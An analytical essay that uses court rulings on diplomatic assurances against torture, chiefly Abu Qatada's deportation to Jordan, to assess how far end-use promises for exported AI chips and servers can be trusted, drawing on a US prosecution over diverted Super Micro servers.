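# How credible are end-use assurances for exported AI chips and models? The evidence from promises about detainees

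## What an assurance is, and why detainee transfers are a useful comparison

A government that deports a terrorism suspect, or lets a company ship advanced computer chips abroad, loses control of what happens next. The other country may torture the suspect, or the chips may end up with a rival's army, so in both situations governments often ask for a promise before the transfer. A diplomatic assurance is a promise by one government to another about how it will treat a transferred person. An end-use assurance is a promise by a buyer, or by the buyer's government, about where an exported item will stay, who will use it and for what.

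### Promises about people

The UN refugee agency, UNHCR (2006), describes a diplomatic assurance as an undertaking by the receiving state about how it will treat the person. That state may accept particular conditions that the sending state has laid down, or promise more broadly to meet its duties under human rights law. States have long used these assurances in extradition, the formal surrender of someone for trial or punishment, most often to rule out the death penalty. More recently, they have sought a harder promise, that the receiving state will not torture people whom the sending state wants to expel as security threats.

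They need that promise because of a rule called non-refoulement. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a state may not return refugees to a place where their lives or freedom would be in danger for reasons such as their religion or political opinions. The Convention allows exceptions for refugees who are a danger to the host country, but the ban on sending anyone to face torture has no exceptions.

In Europe the ban rests on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies. Volou's *Are Diplomatic Assurances Adequate Guarantees of Safety Against Torture and Ill-Treatment?* traces the ban's extension to harm abroad back to the case of Jens Soering, a German whom the United States wanted Britain to extradite for trial on capital murder charges. Britain argued in 1989 that it could not be liable for what happened outside its territory.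 The court disagreed and held that a state is responsible for the foreseeable consequences of handing someone over. A state may not do so if there are substantial grounds for believing that the person faces a real risk of ill-treatment, meaning more than a mere possibility.

Because the ban is absolute, a government has to show that the risk is not real, however dangerous the suspect is. The obvious way to try is to get a promise from the receiving state.

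UNHCR notes that diplomatic assurances usually do not bind a state in law or include a means of enforcement, and that neither the sending state nor the deportee has a legal remedy if the receiving state breaks its word. A sending state asks for an assurance only when it already sees a danger. Lord Phillips, a senior British judge, thought that scepticism about assurances from countries where abuse is endemic came close to a Catch-22: "if you need to ask for assurances you cannot rely on them". He rejected that conclusion, and the European Court of Human Rights later did the same.

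### Promises about chips and models

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100 and B200. Data centers buy servers that each contain several of these chips. Training produces the model weights, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* defines as "the final mathematical parameters that encode an AI system's learned capabilities". A thief can obtain the model by copying its weights and leave the original in place, whereas a chip can be in only one place at a time.

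An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces these licenses. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the destination, the end user and the end use, according to an affidavit in a US Department of Justice case. The same server can therefore need a license for China but not for a neighboring country, which gives a smuggler a reason to lie about where it is going. The rules also cover onward transfer from one foreign country to another.

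BIS can also attach conditions to a license. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires the company receiving the chips to run "rigorous" checks on who its own customers are. A January 2025 rule extended export controls to the weights of some models. It is now defunct, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

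An end-use assurance is usually a written document. BIS Form 711, which appears in an older US Department of Justice case, required exporters or their shippers to identify the end user and the end use. Sellers also ask buyers for written assurances. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the name of a company in Thailand. The man placing the order signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" that the servers were not destined for China, but prosecutors allege that they were. The chipmaker could not verify the Thai end user, and the sale fell through.

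### One deportee

Omar Othman, better known as Abu Qatada, was a radical Jordanian preacher who arrived in Britain in 1993. Britain recognized him as a refugee the next year, after he said that Jordan had tortured him. Jordanian courts later convicted him in his absence of two bombing conspiracies and sentenced him to life in prison for one and 15 years for the other. The British government came to see him as a threat to national security and wanted to deport him.

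Britain sought the assurances from Jordan, and reaching an agreement took years. *Othman (Abu Qatada) v. the United Kingdom* (2012), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, sets out the sequence. In October 2001 the Foreign Office advised that Article 3 ruled out deporting terrorism suspects to Jordan. In May 2003 the foreign secretary agreed that "specific and credible assurances" might be a way round this, and the British embassy in Amman raised the idea in November. The two governments agreed in principle in February 2005, after the prime minister had met the king of Jordan, and signed a memorandum of understanding on August 10, 2005. The next day the British government served Abu Qatada with notice of deportation.

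In the memorandum, Jordan promised humane treatment, a prompt appearance before a judge and a fair trial. If it detained a returned person within three years of their return, an independent body could visit at least once a fortnight and speak to the detainee in private. The Adaleh Centre, a young Jordanian human rights group, took on the monitoring after the first organization Jordan suggested turned it down. A monitor was to accompany the deportee on the journey, stay in weekly contact for the first year and report any concerns to the British government.

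Britain and Jordan did not write down what would follow a breach. A British diplomat told the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), the tribunal that heard Abu Qatada's appeal, to expect "rapidly escalating diplomatic and Ministerial contacts" if Jordan failed to answer questions. The Strasbourg court also relied on the friendship between the two countries. Courthouse News reported that the court thought ill-treatment would have "serious consequences" for Jordan's relationship with Britain.

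In January 2012 the European Court of Human Rights accepted Jordan's promise not to torture Abu Qatada but still blocked his deportation from Britain. There remained a real risk that Jordan would use evidence obtained by torture against him at a retrial, according to the court's press release (European Court of Human Rights, 2012). Britain therefore obtained a second promise, in a treaty that the home secretary, Theresa May, announced in the UK government's *New treaty with Jordan to aid Abu Qatada deportation*. The treaty put the burden on the Jordanian prosecutor to prove "to a high standard" that witnesses had made their statements freely, according to a Council of Europe document in the legal database Lexploria. In May 2013 Abu Qatada accepted that the treaty protected his right to a fair trial and dropped his challenge, according to the BBC's *Profile* of him. Britain deported him that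 year.

Jordan then tried Abu Qatada twice and acquitted him both times, the second time in September 2014. Adam Coogle, who attended both trials for Human Rights Watch (2014), concluded that Jordan had broken the treaty anyway. In the first trial, the court ruled a co-defendant's confession lawful and admitted it despite the allegation of torture, and acquitted Abu Qatada only because nothing corroborated it. In the second, the court quoted the treaty but set aside the disputed statements because it found that they proved too little. Human Rights Watch was not neutral, since it had argued in Strasbourg against any reliance on assurances, but Coogle's account of the rulings is first-hand and detailed. Abu Qatada went free, and May's public response was that "due process" had taken place. If Jordan did break its promise, the British government did not tell it so.

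### One shipment

The buyer of the servers appears in US court papers only as "Company-1", a business in Southeast Asia. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people over its purchases, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a broker. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. The rest of this account is the prosecutors' version.

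In this case the seller needed the promise, because nobody in the deal had a license to send these servers to China and the manufacturer would not approve the orders internally unless Company-1 was the end user. Company-1's executives and the defendants prepared papers naming it as the end user. Liaw and Chang, two of the manufacturer's senior people, had directed those executives to place the orders, so they were involved in making the promise that its compliance staff relied on.

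Many of the servers went from the United States to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. From late April to mid-May 2025, servers worth at least $510 million were diverted.

The compliance staff grew suspicious. As orders rose, they put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying. The manufacturer audited a Company-1 warehouse in August 2025, and in December the Commerce Department made a post-shipment verification visit to confirm that the exported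 goods were where the buyer had said they would be. Both times, the conspirators had set out non-working replicas in place of the servers already in China.

The consequences of a breach are clearer than they were for Jordan, because Congress had set the penalties in advance. Conspiring to violate the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two defendants. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Company-1, whose name was on the promise, is not a defendant either. The spring 2025 servers had been gone for ten months by the time of the indictment.

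### Five questions about a promise

A promise can fail in several ways, and it helps to keep them apart. Five questions do most of the work:

1. Is the promise specific?
2. Can the person who gave it bind those who must keep it?
3. Does the record support it?
4. Can anyone see a breach?
5. Does a breach cost anything?

They condense the Othman factors, the eleven points that the European Court of Human Rights listed in Abu Qatada's case for weighing an assurance, but they give more weight to cost.

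Italy wanted to expel a Tunisian named Saadi and asked Tunisia for guarantees against ill-treatment. As Volou recounts, Tunisia replied that its laws protected prisoners and that it had joined the relevant treaties. This reply fails the first question because it promised nothing about Saadi himself. The certification for the Thai order does much better, since servers either go to China or they don't, but the signer allegedly knew it was false. Specificity makes a broken promise easier to detect, but one can conclude little else from it.

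The second question is whether whoever gives the assurance has authority over the people who must keep it. Jordan's king approved the memorandum, and so did senior officials of the General Intelligence Directorate, the service that would detain Abu Qatada and that systematically tortured Islamist prisoners. The judges considered the officials' approval just as important as the king's. A trading company can vouch for what happens in its own warehouse, but it has much less control over a customer it resells to.

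A recipient's record can point both ways. A UN committee had called torture in Jordan "widespread and routine", but Jordan also had a long and friendly relationship with Britain, and the court gave weight to both facts. A little-known buyer may have hardly any record. The seller can then ask whether the order makes sense for the buyer's business, and someone presumably produced false leases to pass that kind of check.

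Whether anyone can detect a breach depends partly on what was promised and partly on who is checking. Torturers work in secret, and their victims may be too frightened to tell a visitor. An inspector can see a server, but might be looking at a replica. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) separates three things an inspector might want to confirm about a chip: its location, its user and its use. A warehouse visit mostly helps to confirm the location. Avellar also judges that BIS, with a small budget and outdated technology, struggles to carry out even its existing checks, and that the $450 million requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap.

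Human Rights Watch and other groups pointed out in Strasbourg that neither government gains by reporting a breach. The receiving state would be admitting to abuse, and the sending state would be putting its next deportation at risk. Similarly, a seller who finds that a large customer is diverting servers stands to lose that customer. We therefore have to ask both how heavy the penalty is and whether anybody who could impose it wants to know about a breach.

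Detainee transfers are a useful comparison because independent courts have examined the assurances in detail. By 2012 SIAC had heard appeals from seventeen people whom Britain wanted to deport on the basis of assurances, and in Abu Qatada's case expert witnesses were cross-examined extensively on whether Jordan's could be trusted. Export licenses rarely reach a court. The chip cases that do are mostly prosecutions, in which the court decides whether somebody lied, not whether BIS or the seller should have believed them.

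## The test courts apply to a promise about a detainee

The seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights who ruled on Abu Qatada's case in January 2012 had to decide only whether Jordan's assurances removed any real risk that its officials would ill-treat him. Governments may deport foreigners they consider a threat to national security, and the judges said it was not their role to check whether Abu Qatada was one. They also declined to rule on whether governments should seek assurances at all, though they acknowledged widespread international concern about the practice.

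### Where the judges start

A person facing deportation must produce evidence of a real risk of ill-treatment, and the government must then dispel any doubts about it. Britain accepted that Abu Qatada would face such a risk in Jordan without the assurances, so its case rested on them.

The court weighs an assurance together with the general human rights situation in the receiving state and the detainee's own circumstances. An assurance is never enough on its own. The judges ask whether it would protect this person in practice, given conditions at the time, so a promise can lose its value if the government that made it changes.

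Before examining the promise itself, the judges ask whether the situation in the receiving state is so bad that no assurance from it can carry any weight. They expected the answer to be yes only in rare cases, and Russia was the sending state in all four examples they cited. If the answer is no, they assess the quality of the assurances and then whether they can rely on them, given how the receiving state behaves. An excellent assurance from a state with a dreadful record can therefore still fail.

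SIAC, the British tribunal that had already dismissed Abu Qatada's appeal, used its own, shorter test. The promise had to be one that would prevent ill-treatment if kept. The receiving state had to have given it in good faith, there had to be an objective basis for believing that the state would keep it, and it had to be possible to verify that the state did.

### The eleven factors

The European Court of Human Rights listed eleven factors for assessing the quality and reliability of assurances. The table groups them under the five questions set out earlier and keeps the court's numbering.

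| Question | What the judges look at |
| --- | --- |
| Is the promise specific? | (1) Has the court seen the terms? (2) Are they specific, or general and vague? |
| Can the person who gave it bind those who must keep it? | (3) Who gave the promise, and can that person bind the state? (4) If central government gave it, will local authorities abide by it? |
| Does the record support it? | (6) Has the receiving state joined the European Convention? (7) How long and strong are relations between the two states, and has the receiving state kept similar promises? (10) Has it ill-treated this person before? (11) Have the sending state's own courts examined whether the promise is reliable? |
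| Can anyone see a breach? | (5) Is the treatment in question legal or illegal in the receiving state? (8) Can diplomats or other monitors check compliance, and do the person's lawyers have unfettered access? |
| Does a breach cost anything? | (9) Does the receiving state have an effective system against torture, including a willingness to work with international monitors, investigate allegations and punish those responsible? |

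Some of these factors could be grouped differently. Relations between the two states affect what a state would lose by breaking its word, as well as being part of the record, since a close ally would lose more. The question about the sending state's courts is about how well someone has already tested the evidence, which isn't quite the same as a record.

The courts' test barely covers the consequences of breaking a promise. Judges consider whether the receiving state punishes its own torturers, but no factor covers what the sending state will do if it discovers a breach. In Abu Qatada's case, the judges filled this gap with predictions about diplomacy.

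The judges described the list as open-ended and set no weights or pass mark. Jordan did badly on several points. It is outside the European Convention, it rarely prosecuted torturers, and Abu Qatada said its officials had tortured him before. Torture was already illegal there, which counts against a promise for a reason Canadian judges had explained ten years earlier.

### Why a promise not to execute is easier to trust

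Canada wanted to deport a refugee named Suresh to Sri Lanka over alleged fundraising linked to a terrorist organization. In *Suresh v. Canada (M.C.I.)* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada sent the case back to the minister because the government had not shown Suresh the material it relied on or given him a fair chance to answer it. The court also gave some guidance on assurances, which the European Court of Human Rights later cited.

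The Canadian judges distinguished promises not to apply the death penalty from promises not to torture. A court has to pass a death sentence and officials have to carry it out, so a government that has promised not to execute someone can stop the process, and outsiders can usually find out if it doesn't. Torture is a crime that officials commit in secret, sometimes because their government cannot control them. Promises about the death penalty are therefore "easier to monitor and generally more reliable" than promises about torture.

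The judges were wary of relying too heavily on a promise not to torture from a state that had tortured before. They suggested that the minister look at the state's human rights record, its record of keeping assurances and its ability to keep this one, especially if it might not control its security forces. They also held that the refugee must have a chance to dispute the value of the promise.

A later Canadian case, which the Strasbourg judges summarized, illustrates the distinction. China wanted Lai Cheong Sing and others returned to stand trial for smuggling and bribery, and promised in a diplomatic note that it would neither sentence them to death nor torture them. In 2007 Canada's Federal Court accepted the promise about the death penalty, because China's highest court would ensure that judges kept it. The Canadian official handling the case had also accepted the promise about torture,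 reasoning that the fugitives were too notorious for China to torture. The court called that reasoning patently unreasonable, since fame cannot protect a prisoner if nobody learns of the torture.

The *Suresh* distinction rests on two things, whether an act is lawful and whether it is visible. Legality and visibility go together for executions and torture, but they may not for exported goods. A trader who resells a server to a forbidden customer may break no law of the country they live in and will still try to hide the sale. A promise not to execute a detainee can be checked mainly because executions are visible, so visibility is the more useful of the two for judging promises about chips.

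### What Jordan put in writing

In its 2005 memorandum with Britain, Jordan also agreed to give a returned person adequate food, accommodation and medical care, to tell them promptly why it was holding them, and to allow religious observance. A separate letter recorded that Jordan could give assurances against the death penalty in individual cases. Either government could withdraw from the memorandum on six months' notice, but its terms would continue to apply to anyone Britain had already returned.

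SIAC noted that Jordan had not expressly promised prompt access to a lawyer, recorded interviews, independent medical examinations or a ban on undisclosed places of detention, though it thought that other arrangements covered most of these in practice. The Arabic text also gave a returned person a right to monitoring for three years after return, while the English text gave that right to anyone detained within those three years. The two governments later agreed in diplomatic notes that monitoring of such a detainee would last as long as the detention did.

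The Adaleh Centre's terms of reference were stronger than the memorandum. Its monitors were to be experts trained to recognize the signs of torture, and they were to visit detainees frequently and without notice, see them in private and arrange a medical examination whenever they had concerns. They were also to find out promptly if Jordan moved a detainee, attend court hearings and send frank reports to Britain. SIAC expected three visits a week early in a detention.

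The centre was much less impressive than its instructions. It was founded only in 2003, and SIAC remarked on its "relative inexperience and scale". By 2009 Britain had given it £774,898 for training and to build up a group of experts, but it still had no direct experience of monitoring when the Strasbourg judges ruled. Christophe Wilcke of Human Rights Watch had discussed Abu Qatada's case with the head of the centre, who appeared to be hearing details of the British proceedings for the first time. Rana Refahi, a barrister who made inquiries in Jordan and gave evidence for Abu Qatada, reported claims that the head had strong family links to the security services.

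Jordan's General Intelligence Directorate (GID) was not used to outsiders either. It had boycotted Adaleh's workshops for eighteen months. In 2006 it refused to let the UN's expert on torture speak privately to its detainees, despite an earlier agreement that he would have free access.

### Why the court accepted the promise

The judges found it proved beyond reasonable doubt that Jordan's GID tortured systematically, and said that its officers acted with impunity. They also observed that the British diplomat whose evidence they relied on tended to understate the problem.

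Abu Qatada's lawyers argued that a state that ignores its binding treaties against torture is unlikely to respect a non-binding memorandum on the same subject. The judges replied that a state's failure to honor treaties was at most one factor in judging a separate promise to one country. They also agreed with Lord Phillips that systematic torture in a state does not automatically rule out relying on its assurances.

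They gave this promise weight because it was more detailed and formal than any they had examined before, SIAC had tested it in a full hearing, and the king and senior GID officers backed it. The judges also thought that Abu Qatada's fame would protect him, since mistreating him would damage relations with Britain and cause an international outcry. His lawyers argued that his fame made him more likely to be abused.

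Torture could be "widespread and routine" in Jordan and yet not a real risk for Abu Qatada, because the court's question was about one prisoner. SIAC had found that an "ordinary Islamist extremist" would be at real risk in GID custody before charge. In its view, the memorandum, the visits and the publicity set Abu Qatada apart from such a prisoner, and senior officers would prevent abuse in his case, if only out of self-interest. The Strasbourg judges broadly agreed. They predicted that the GID would make an exception for him, and nothing in their reasoning suggests that other detainees were any safer.

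A detainee is in most danger in the first hours and days, but Jordan had promised only to bring Abu Qatada "promptly" before a judge or similar officer. The judges said the memorandum would have been considerably stronger if it had set a short deadline and specified a civilian judge. Jordanian law helped a little, because it required a prosecutor to see him within twenty-four hours and entitled him to have a lawyer there. The monitors travelling with him would also probably stay for part of the first day. By contrast, when Sweden relied on assurances to send an Egyptian named Alzery home, its diplomats did not visit him for five weeks.

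The judges were seriously concerned that there would probably be no lawyer present during GID questioning, but thought the other safeguards substantially reduced the risk. They accepted that the memorandum might not bind anyone under Jordanian law, and that a promise not to do something illegal deserves more scepticism. They weighed these points against Jordan's strong incentive not to be seen breaking its word.

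The judges agreed with SIAC that the important thing about Adaleh was that somebody would visit at all. British money gave the centre some independence, at least from Jordan. The judges found it implausible that the GID would keep monitors out by telling them that Abu Qatada did not want to see them, since this would immediately set off the diplomatic protests that a British official had described to SIAC. They concluded that Adaleh could verify the promise "despite its limitations", and that sending Abu Qatada back would not expose him to a real risk of ill-treatment.

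### The risk that the memorandum missed

Abu Qatada still won, on a different point. Jordan was going to retry him for the two bombing conspiracies. The main evidence in each case was a statement by a co-defendant who said GID officers had tortured him. One of them, Abu Hawsher, said interrogators had beaten the soles of his feet so badly that the skin came off when he washed. The other, Al-Hamasher, said in his appeal that a GID officer had admitted destroying the tapes of his interrogation on a superior's orders and had refused to name the superior.

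Article 6 of the European Convention, which guarantees a fair trial, stops a deportation only if the person risks a "flagrant denial of justice", meaning unfairness so basic that it destroys the right. British judges disagreed about whether this retrial would be that unfair. SIAC thought that the Jordanian court would very probably admit the statements and that the trial would probably be unfair, but not completely so. The Court of Appeal ruled for Abu Qatada on this point in 2008, and the House of Lords reversed it the next year. Lord Phillips held that Britain did not have to keep a terrorism suspect merely because it lacked a high degree of assurance about the evidence a foreign court would hear.

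The Strasbourg judges agreed with the Court of Appeal. They held that a trial that relies on torture evidence is immoral and illegal, and that its outcome is entirely unreliable. Abu Qatada had to show only a real risk that the evidence came from torture, not that it more likely than not did, because interrogators work in secret and know how to leave no marks, and Jordan's State Security Court had shown little readiness to investigate complaints. This was the first time in the twenty-two years since the Soering case that the court had found that an expulsion would violate Article 6.

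Jordan had promised a fair trial, in wording close to Article 6 itself. But it had not promised to exclude evidence obtained by torture, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's summary of the ruling, *Suspected terrorist may not be deported to Jordan* (2012). Anderson and Walker (2017), in *Deportation with Assurances*, a review for the British government, trace the gap to the negotiations, in which Britain had concentrated on ill-treatment. The assurances were therefore specific enough about ill-treatment but too vague about torture evidence. Export assurances can have the same kind of gap, since a buyer can promise in detail that a server will stay in a certain building and leave open who may use it over a network.

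Britain first tried to close the gap with further assurances. In April 2012 Theresa May, the home secretary, told the House of Commons that she was "confident of our eventual success", according to a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 12th November 2012* (2012). SIAC ruled against her on 12 November. The tribunal did not doubt Jordan's sincerity, and found that the country's judges and ministers were "determined to ensure" a fair trial. It said that if it only had to decide in general terms whether the trial would be flagrantly unfair, it would answer no. But the assurances did not remove the risk that the Jordanian court would use the two statements.

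The obstacle was that a Jordanian defendant who had confessed to a prosecutor had to prove that the confession was involuntary, and goodwill among ministers did not change that. SIAC held that the burden needed to move to the prosecution, and the treaty that the two governments signed in March 2013 moved it. If a court in the sending state had already found a real risk that a statement came from torture, Jordanian prosecutors could not use the statement unless they proved "beyond any doubt" that the witness had given it freely. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe body that supervises how states carry out the court's judgments, published the treaty's text with a letter from Britain.

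Findings by British judges therefore had a direct effect in a Jordanian court. Britain also told the committee that the treaty bound the State Security Court and overrode other Jordanian law. The king and the GID's senior officers could credibly promise how GID officers would behave, but the promise about evidence depended on judges, so Britain needed something with the force of law in Jordan.

The treaty took effect on July 1, 2013, and Abu Qatada left that month. He had dropped his challenge, so no court ruled on whether the treaty was enough. The home secretary also certified that any new appeal would be clearly unfounded, so an appeal would not have delayed his removal. The Committee of Ministers closed the case in September 2013 and regretted that Britain had not kept it informed until after the deportation. If Coogle is right that Jordan later broke the treaty, even a binding and very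 specific promise did not secure full compliance.

### The strongest objection

Some critics object to assurances in principle. Giuffré (2013), in *An Appraisal of Diplomatic Assurances One Year after Othman (Abu Qatada)*, argues that relying on them risks making human rights a political matter for the executive to manage. The worry is fair, but it doesn't show that the judges misjudged the danger to Abu Qatada.

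A more damaging objection is that the safeguards the judges relied on depended on one another. The judges conceded that fame does not protect a man whom officers torture in secret, but answered that Abu Qatada, unlike Lai Cheong Sing, would have monitors. The monitors were inexperienced and their head might have had awkward family ties, but the judges expected Jordanian and international groups to scrutinize them, and Britain to react if something went wrong. Yet Britain and the outside groups would learn what happened inside a GID building mainly from the monitors. If the monitors missed the abuse, or Abu Qatada was too frightened to tell them, neither his fame nor Britain's friendship with Jordan would help him. The human rights groups that intervened in the case had warned that visits often fail in this way.

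The best reply is that the court had to rule out only a real risk, not every risk, and that monitoring can deter torture without being certain to detect it. The GID had been able to hide torture partly by holding people alone for long periods, and Jordan's own National Centre for Human Rights had noted that long detention prevented doctors from finding the evidence. An officer who expects the prisoner to talk to an outsider in private within days, with the British embassy waiting for the report, runs a much greater risk of being caught. Abu Qatada also had lawyers in Britain, journalists following his case and a public trial ahead of him.

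David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, saw how this worked when he visited Jordan in March 2014. Abu Qatada and one other man whom Britain had returned were in prison there. Anderson and Walker report that the embassy spoke to Adaleh every day and often raised its concerns with the Jordanian authorities. This took about half of one employee's time. Anderson was struck by the courage and commitment of Adaleh's staff.

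He also heard that monitors could not always make the weekly visits their terms required, and that there was friction over officers and cameras on prison visits, although Jordan had promised private interviews. In 2009 a British official had assured the Strasbourg court that Adaleh took no money from the Jordanian government. By 2014, 70 percent of its work was for that government, and it feared losing contracts if it monitored for Britain. This evidence supports the court in that the visits took place and the embassy followed them up, but it is less reassuring about privacy, without which a detainee is unlikely to report abuse.

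On balance, the court's ruling on torture looks defensible for a prisoner as famous as Abu Qatada, for whom two governments and a full-time monitoring staff were prepared to take this much trouble, but it would be much harder to defend for someone obscure. Anderson thought that deportation with assurances could still be used in prominent cases that justified the cost, provided that governments took "laborious care". Britain stopped paying Adaleh for the monitoring in 2016, three years after Abu Qatada's return.

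## Which promises courts accepted and which they rejected

The European Court of Human Rights accepted Jordan's promise not to ill-treat Abu Qatada, but fifteen years earlier it had rejected a similar promise from India. Britain wanted to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh separatist leader living there, as a threat to national security. He had already been tortured in the Indian state of Punjab. India assured Britain that he would have the same legal protection as any other citizen and no reason to expect mistreatment by the authorities.

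### Promises that depended on somebody else

In November 1996 the judges accepted India's good faith but doubted its control over its own security forces, some of whose members went on abusing people despite the efforts of the government, the courts and the national human rights commission. Britain's offer to fly Chahal to whichever Indian airport he chose did not change their view, because there was evidence that Punjab police had pursued their targets far outside the state.

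The judges also thought that Chahal's high profile would probably increase the danger to him, but in 2012 the same court thought that fame would protect Abu Qatada. The difference probably lies in who was expected to do the harm. Senior officers of Jordan's security service had backed the promise, so a scandal would hurt people who could prevent the abuse. A police officer in Punjab had much less reason to care about embarrassing the government in Delhi.

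According to Anderson and Walker, the seven dissenting judges would have let a government weigh national security against the risk where there was substantial doubt that ill-treatment would happen. The majority kept the ban absolute, and held that a government could detain someone for deportation only while it was working to deport them. Britain could therefore neither send such suspects home nor hold them indefinitely, so between 2005 and 2011 it negotiated general assurances with Jordan, Libya, Lebanon, Algeria, Ethiopia and Morocco.

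Control also mattered when British judges considered American promises about Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. The United States wanted to try him for obtaining and publishing secret documents. In January 2021 a London judge refused to extradite him because she thought the harshest American prison conditions would drive him to suicide. The United States then promised not to hold him in its highest-security federal prison or impose "special administrative measures", which cut a prisoner off from almost all contact, unless he later did something to justify them. It also promised suitable medical care and said he could apply to serve any sentence in his native Australia.

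The High Court accepted these promises in December 2021 and allowed the extradition. The judges treated them as solemn undertakings by one government to another and saw no reason to suspect bad faith. Assange's lawyers objected that the exception left the United States free to impose the conditions anyway, but the judges thought a government could reasonably make lenient treatment depend on how the prisoner behaved. The United States did not offer a monitor, and the court did not ask for one. The promise came from the same government that runs the federal prisons, and Assange would have had American lawyers and courts to complain to.

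In March 2024 the High Court asked the United States for further assurances that Assange could rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, that his nationality would not prejudice his trial, and that he would not face the death penalty. The judges accepted the answer on the death penalty, which prosecutors can rule out by not seeking it. On free speech, the United States promised only that Assange could "seek to rely" on the First Amendment, because American courts would decide whether it applied to him. In May 2024 the High Court gave him permission to appeal on free speech and nationality. He pleaded guilty the next month under a plea deal and went home to Australia, so the court never decided the appeal.

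American officials were willing to promise what prosecutors and prison staff would do, but could not promise how a judge would rule. Britain had the same difficulty with Jordan over torture evidence, and needed a treaty to resolve it. A trade ministry that vouches for a data center is in a similar position if the operator is a private company it cannot direct.

### A reply about laws and treaties

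Tunisia had given the Italian government much less about Saadi, whom a Tunisian military court had convicted of terrorism offenses in his absence. In two notes that Volou quotes, Tunisia cited its laws and unnamed treaties and said it would accept the transfer of Tunisians imprisoned abroad "in strict conformity with the national legislation in force".

The European Court of Human Rights ruled in February 2008 that these notes did not remove the risk. The judges held that good laws are not enough where reliable sources report that the authorities resort to or tolerate abuse. They added that even if Tunisia had given Italy everything it asked for, they would still have had to examine whether the promise would work in practice.

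A state's record of torture makes judges demand more from its promise, but doesn't always lead them to reject it. Four years after Saadi's case, the same court accepted a detailed promise from Jordan, whose security service also tortured systematically. Volou infers that the general situation in the receiving state decides such cases, and that a more specific promise would have made no difference to Saadi. That may be right about Tunisia, but the Jordan decision means it cannot be a general rule.

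### Libya, Algeria and the problem of checking

Britain's October 2005 memorandum with Libya was much more detailed than Tunisia's notes. It resembled the Jordanian one and also provided for a monitoring body. Britain wanted to use it to deport two Libyans whom the courts called DD and AS. In April 2007 SIAC, the tribunal that also heard Abu Qatada's appeal, ruled against the government.

SIAC thought Libya would probably keep its word, but a real risk can exist even when a breach is unlikely. Libya's policy depended on Colonel Gaddafi, and the tribunal could not rule out that he would suddenly decide something else mattered more than good relations with Britain. The monitors would come from a foundation headed by one of his sons, so they were unlikely to stand up to him. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in 2008. Gaddafi lost power three years later, so the government that made the promise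 could no longer have kept it for anyone Britain had sent back.

Algeria refused to accept independent monitors, but Britain still won its Algerian cases at first. Britain relied on written assurances about individual men, who could stay in touch with the British embassy. SIAC found that political conditions in Algeria had improved and that the Algerian government had good reasons to keep its word. It also expected Amnesty International and other campaigners to discover and publicize any breach.

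In February 2009 the House of Lords dismissed the men's appeals in *RB (Algeria)*, the same ruling that went against Abu Qatada. The Lords held that whether a promise removes a real risk is a question of fact for the tribunal, and that they could intervene only if the tribunal had made an error of law or been irrational. The ruling therefore does not show that the Lords would have trusted Algeria themselves, so it is weaker support for unmonitored promises than it looks.

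The Algerian cases went back to SIAC after further appeals. In April 2016 the tribunal ruled that Algeria's assurances were not good enough, because it was no longer satisfied that Britain could reliably find out whether Algeria was keeping its word. One of the men who won, U, had lost in the House of Lords seven years earlier. The British government did not appeal. In 2017 Anderson and Walker called objective verification the key consideration in arranging a safe return.

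By then Algeria had become the main destination under the policy, receiving nine of the twelve people Britain had removed with assurances by 2013. The 2009 judgment shows that a court may accept informal checking if it trusts the receiving state's motives, but the 2016 ruling shows that this trust may not last. A seller who approved a chip buyer some years ago on similar grounds should perhaps review that approval.

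### Rwanda's promise to Israel

Britain's agreement with Rwanda concerned asylum seekers, not terrorism suspects. Under a memorandum of April 2022, Rwanda would take people who had arrived in Britain without permission, decide their asylum claims and let successful claimants stay. Rwanda promised not to send anyone on to a country where they would be in danger. The main fear was therefore onward transfer, in which the receiving state sends a person to a third state. Lawyers call this chain refoulement when it leads to persecution or torture.

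In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda was unlawful. The High Court had largely deferred to the government's assessment of Rwanda's promises. The Supreme Court held that judges had to assess the risk for themselves on all the evidence, and it gave particular weight to what UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, knew from working in Rwanda. Between 2020 and 2022 Rwanda had rejected every asylum claim by people from Afghanistan, Syria and Yemen, although all three countries were at war or in turmoil.

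Rwanda had also made a similar promise to Israel, which sent Eritrean and Sudanese asylum seekers there between 2013 and 2018 on the understanding that Rwanda would not return them to danger. Rwandan officials routinely moved them to Uganda in secret. The British judges accepted that Rwanda had entered the new agreement in good faith and had incentives to keep it, but doubted that it could. Its officials would have needed training and a different attitude to asylum, and signing the agreement would not provide either.

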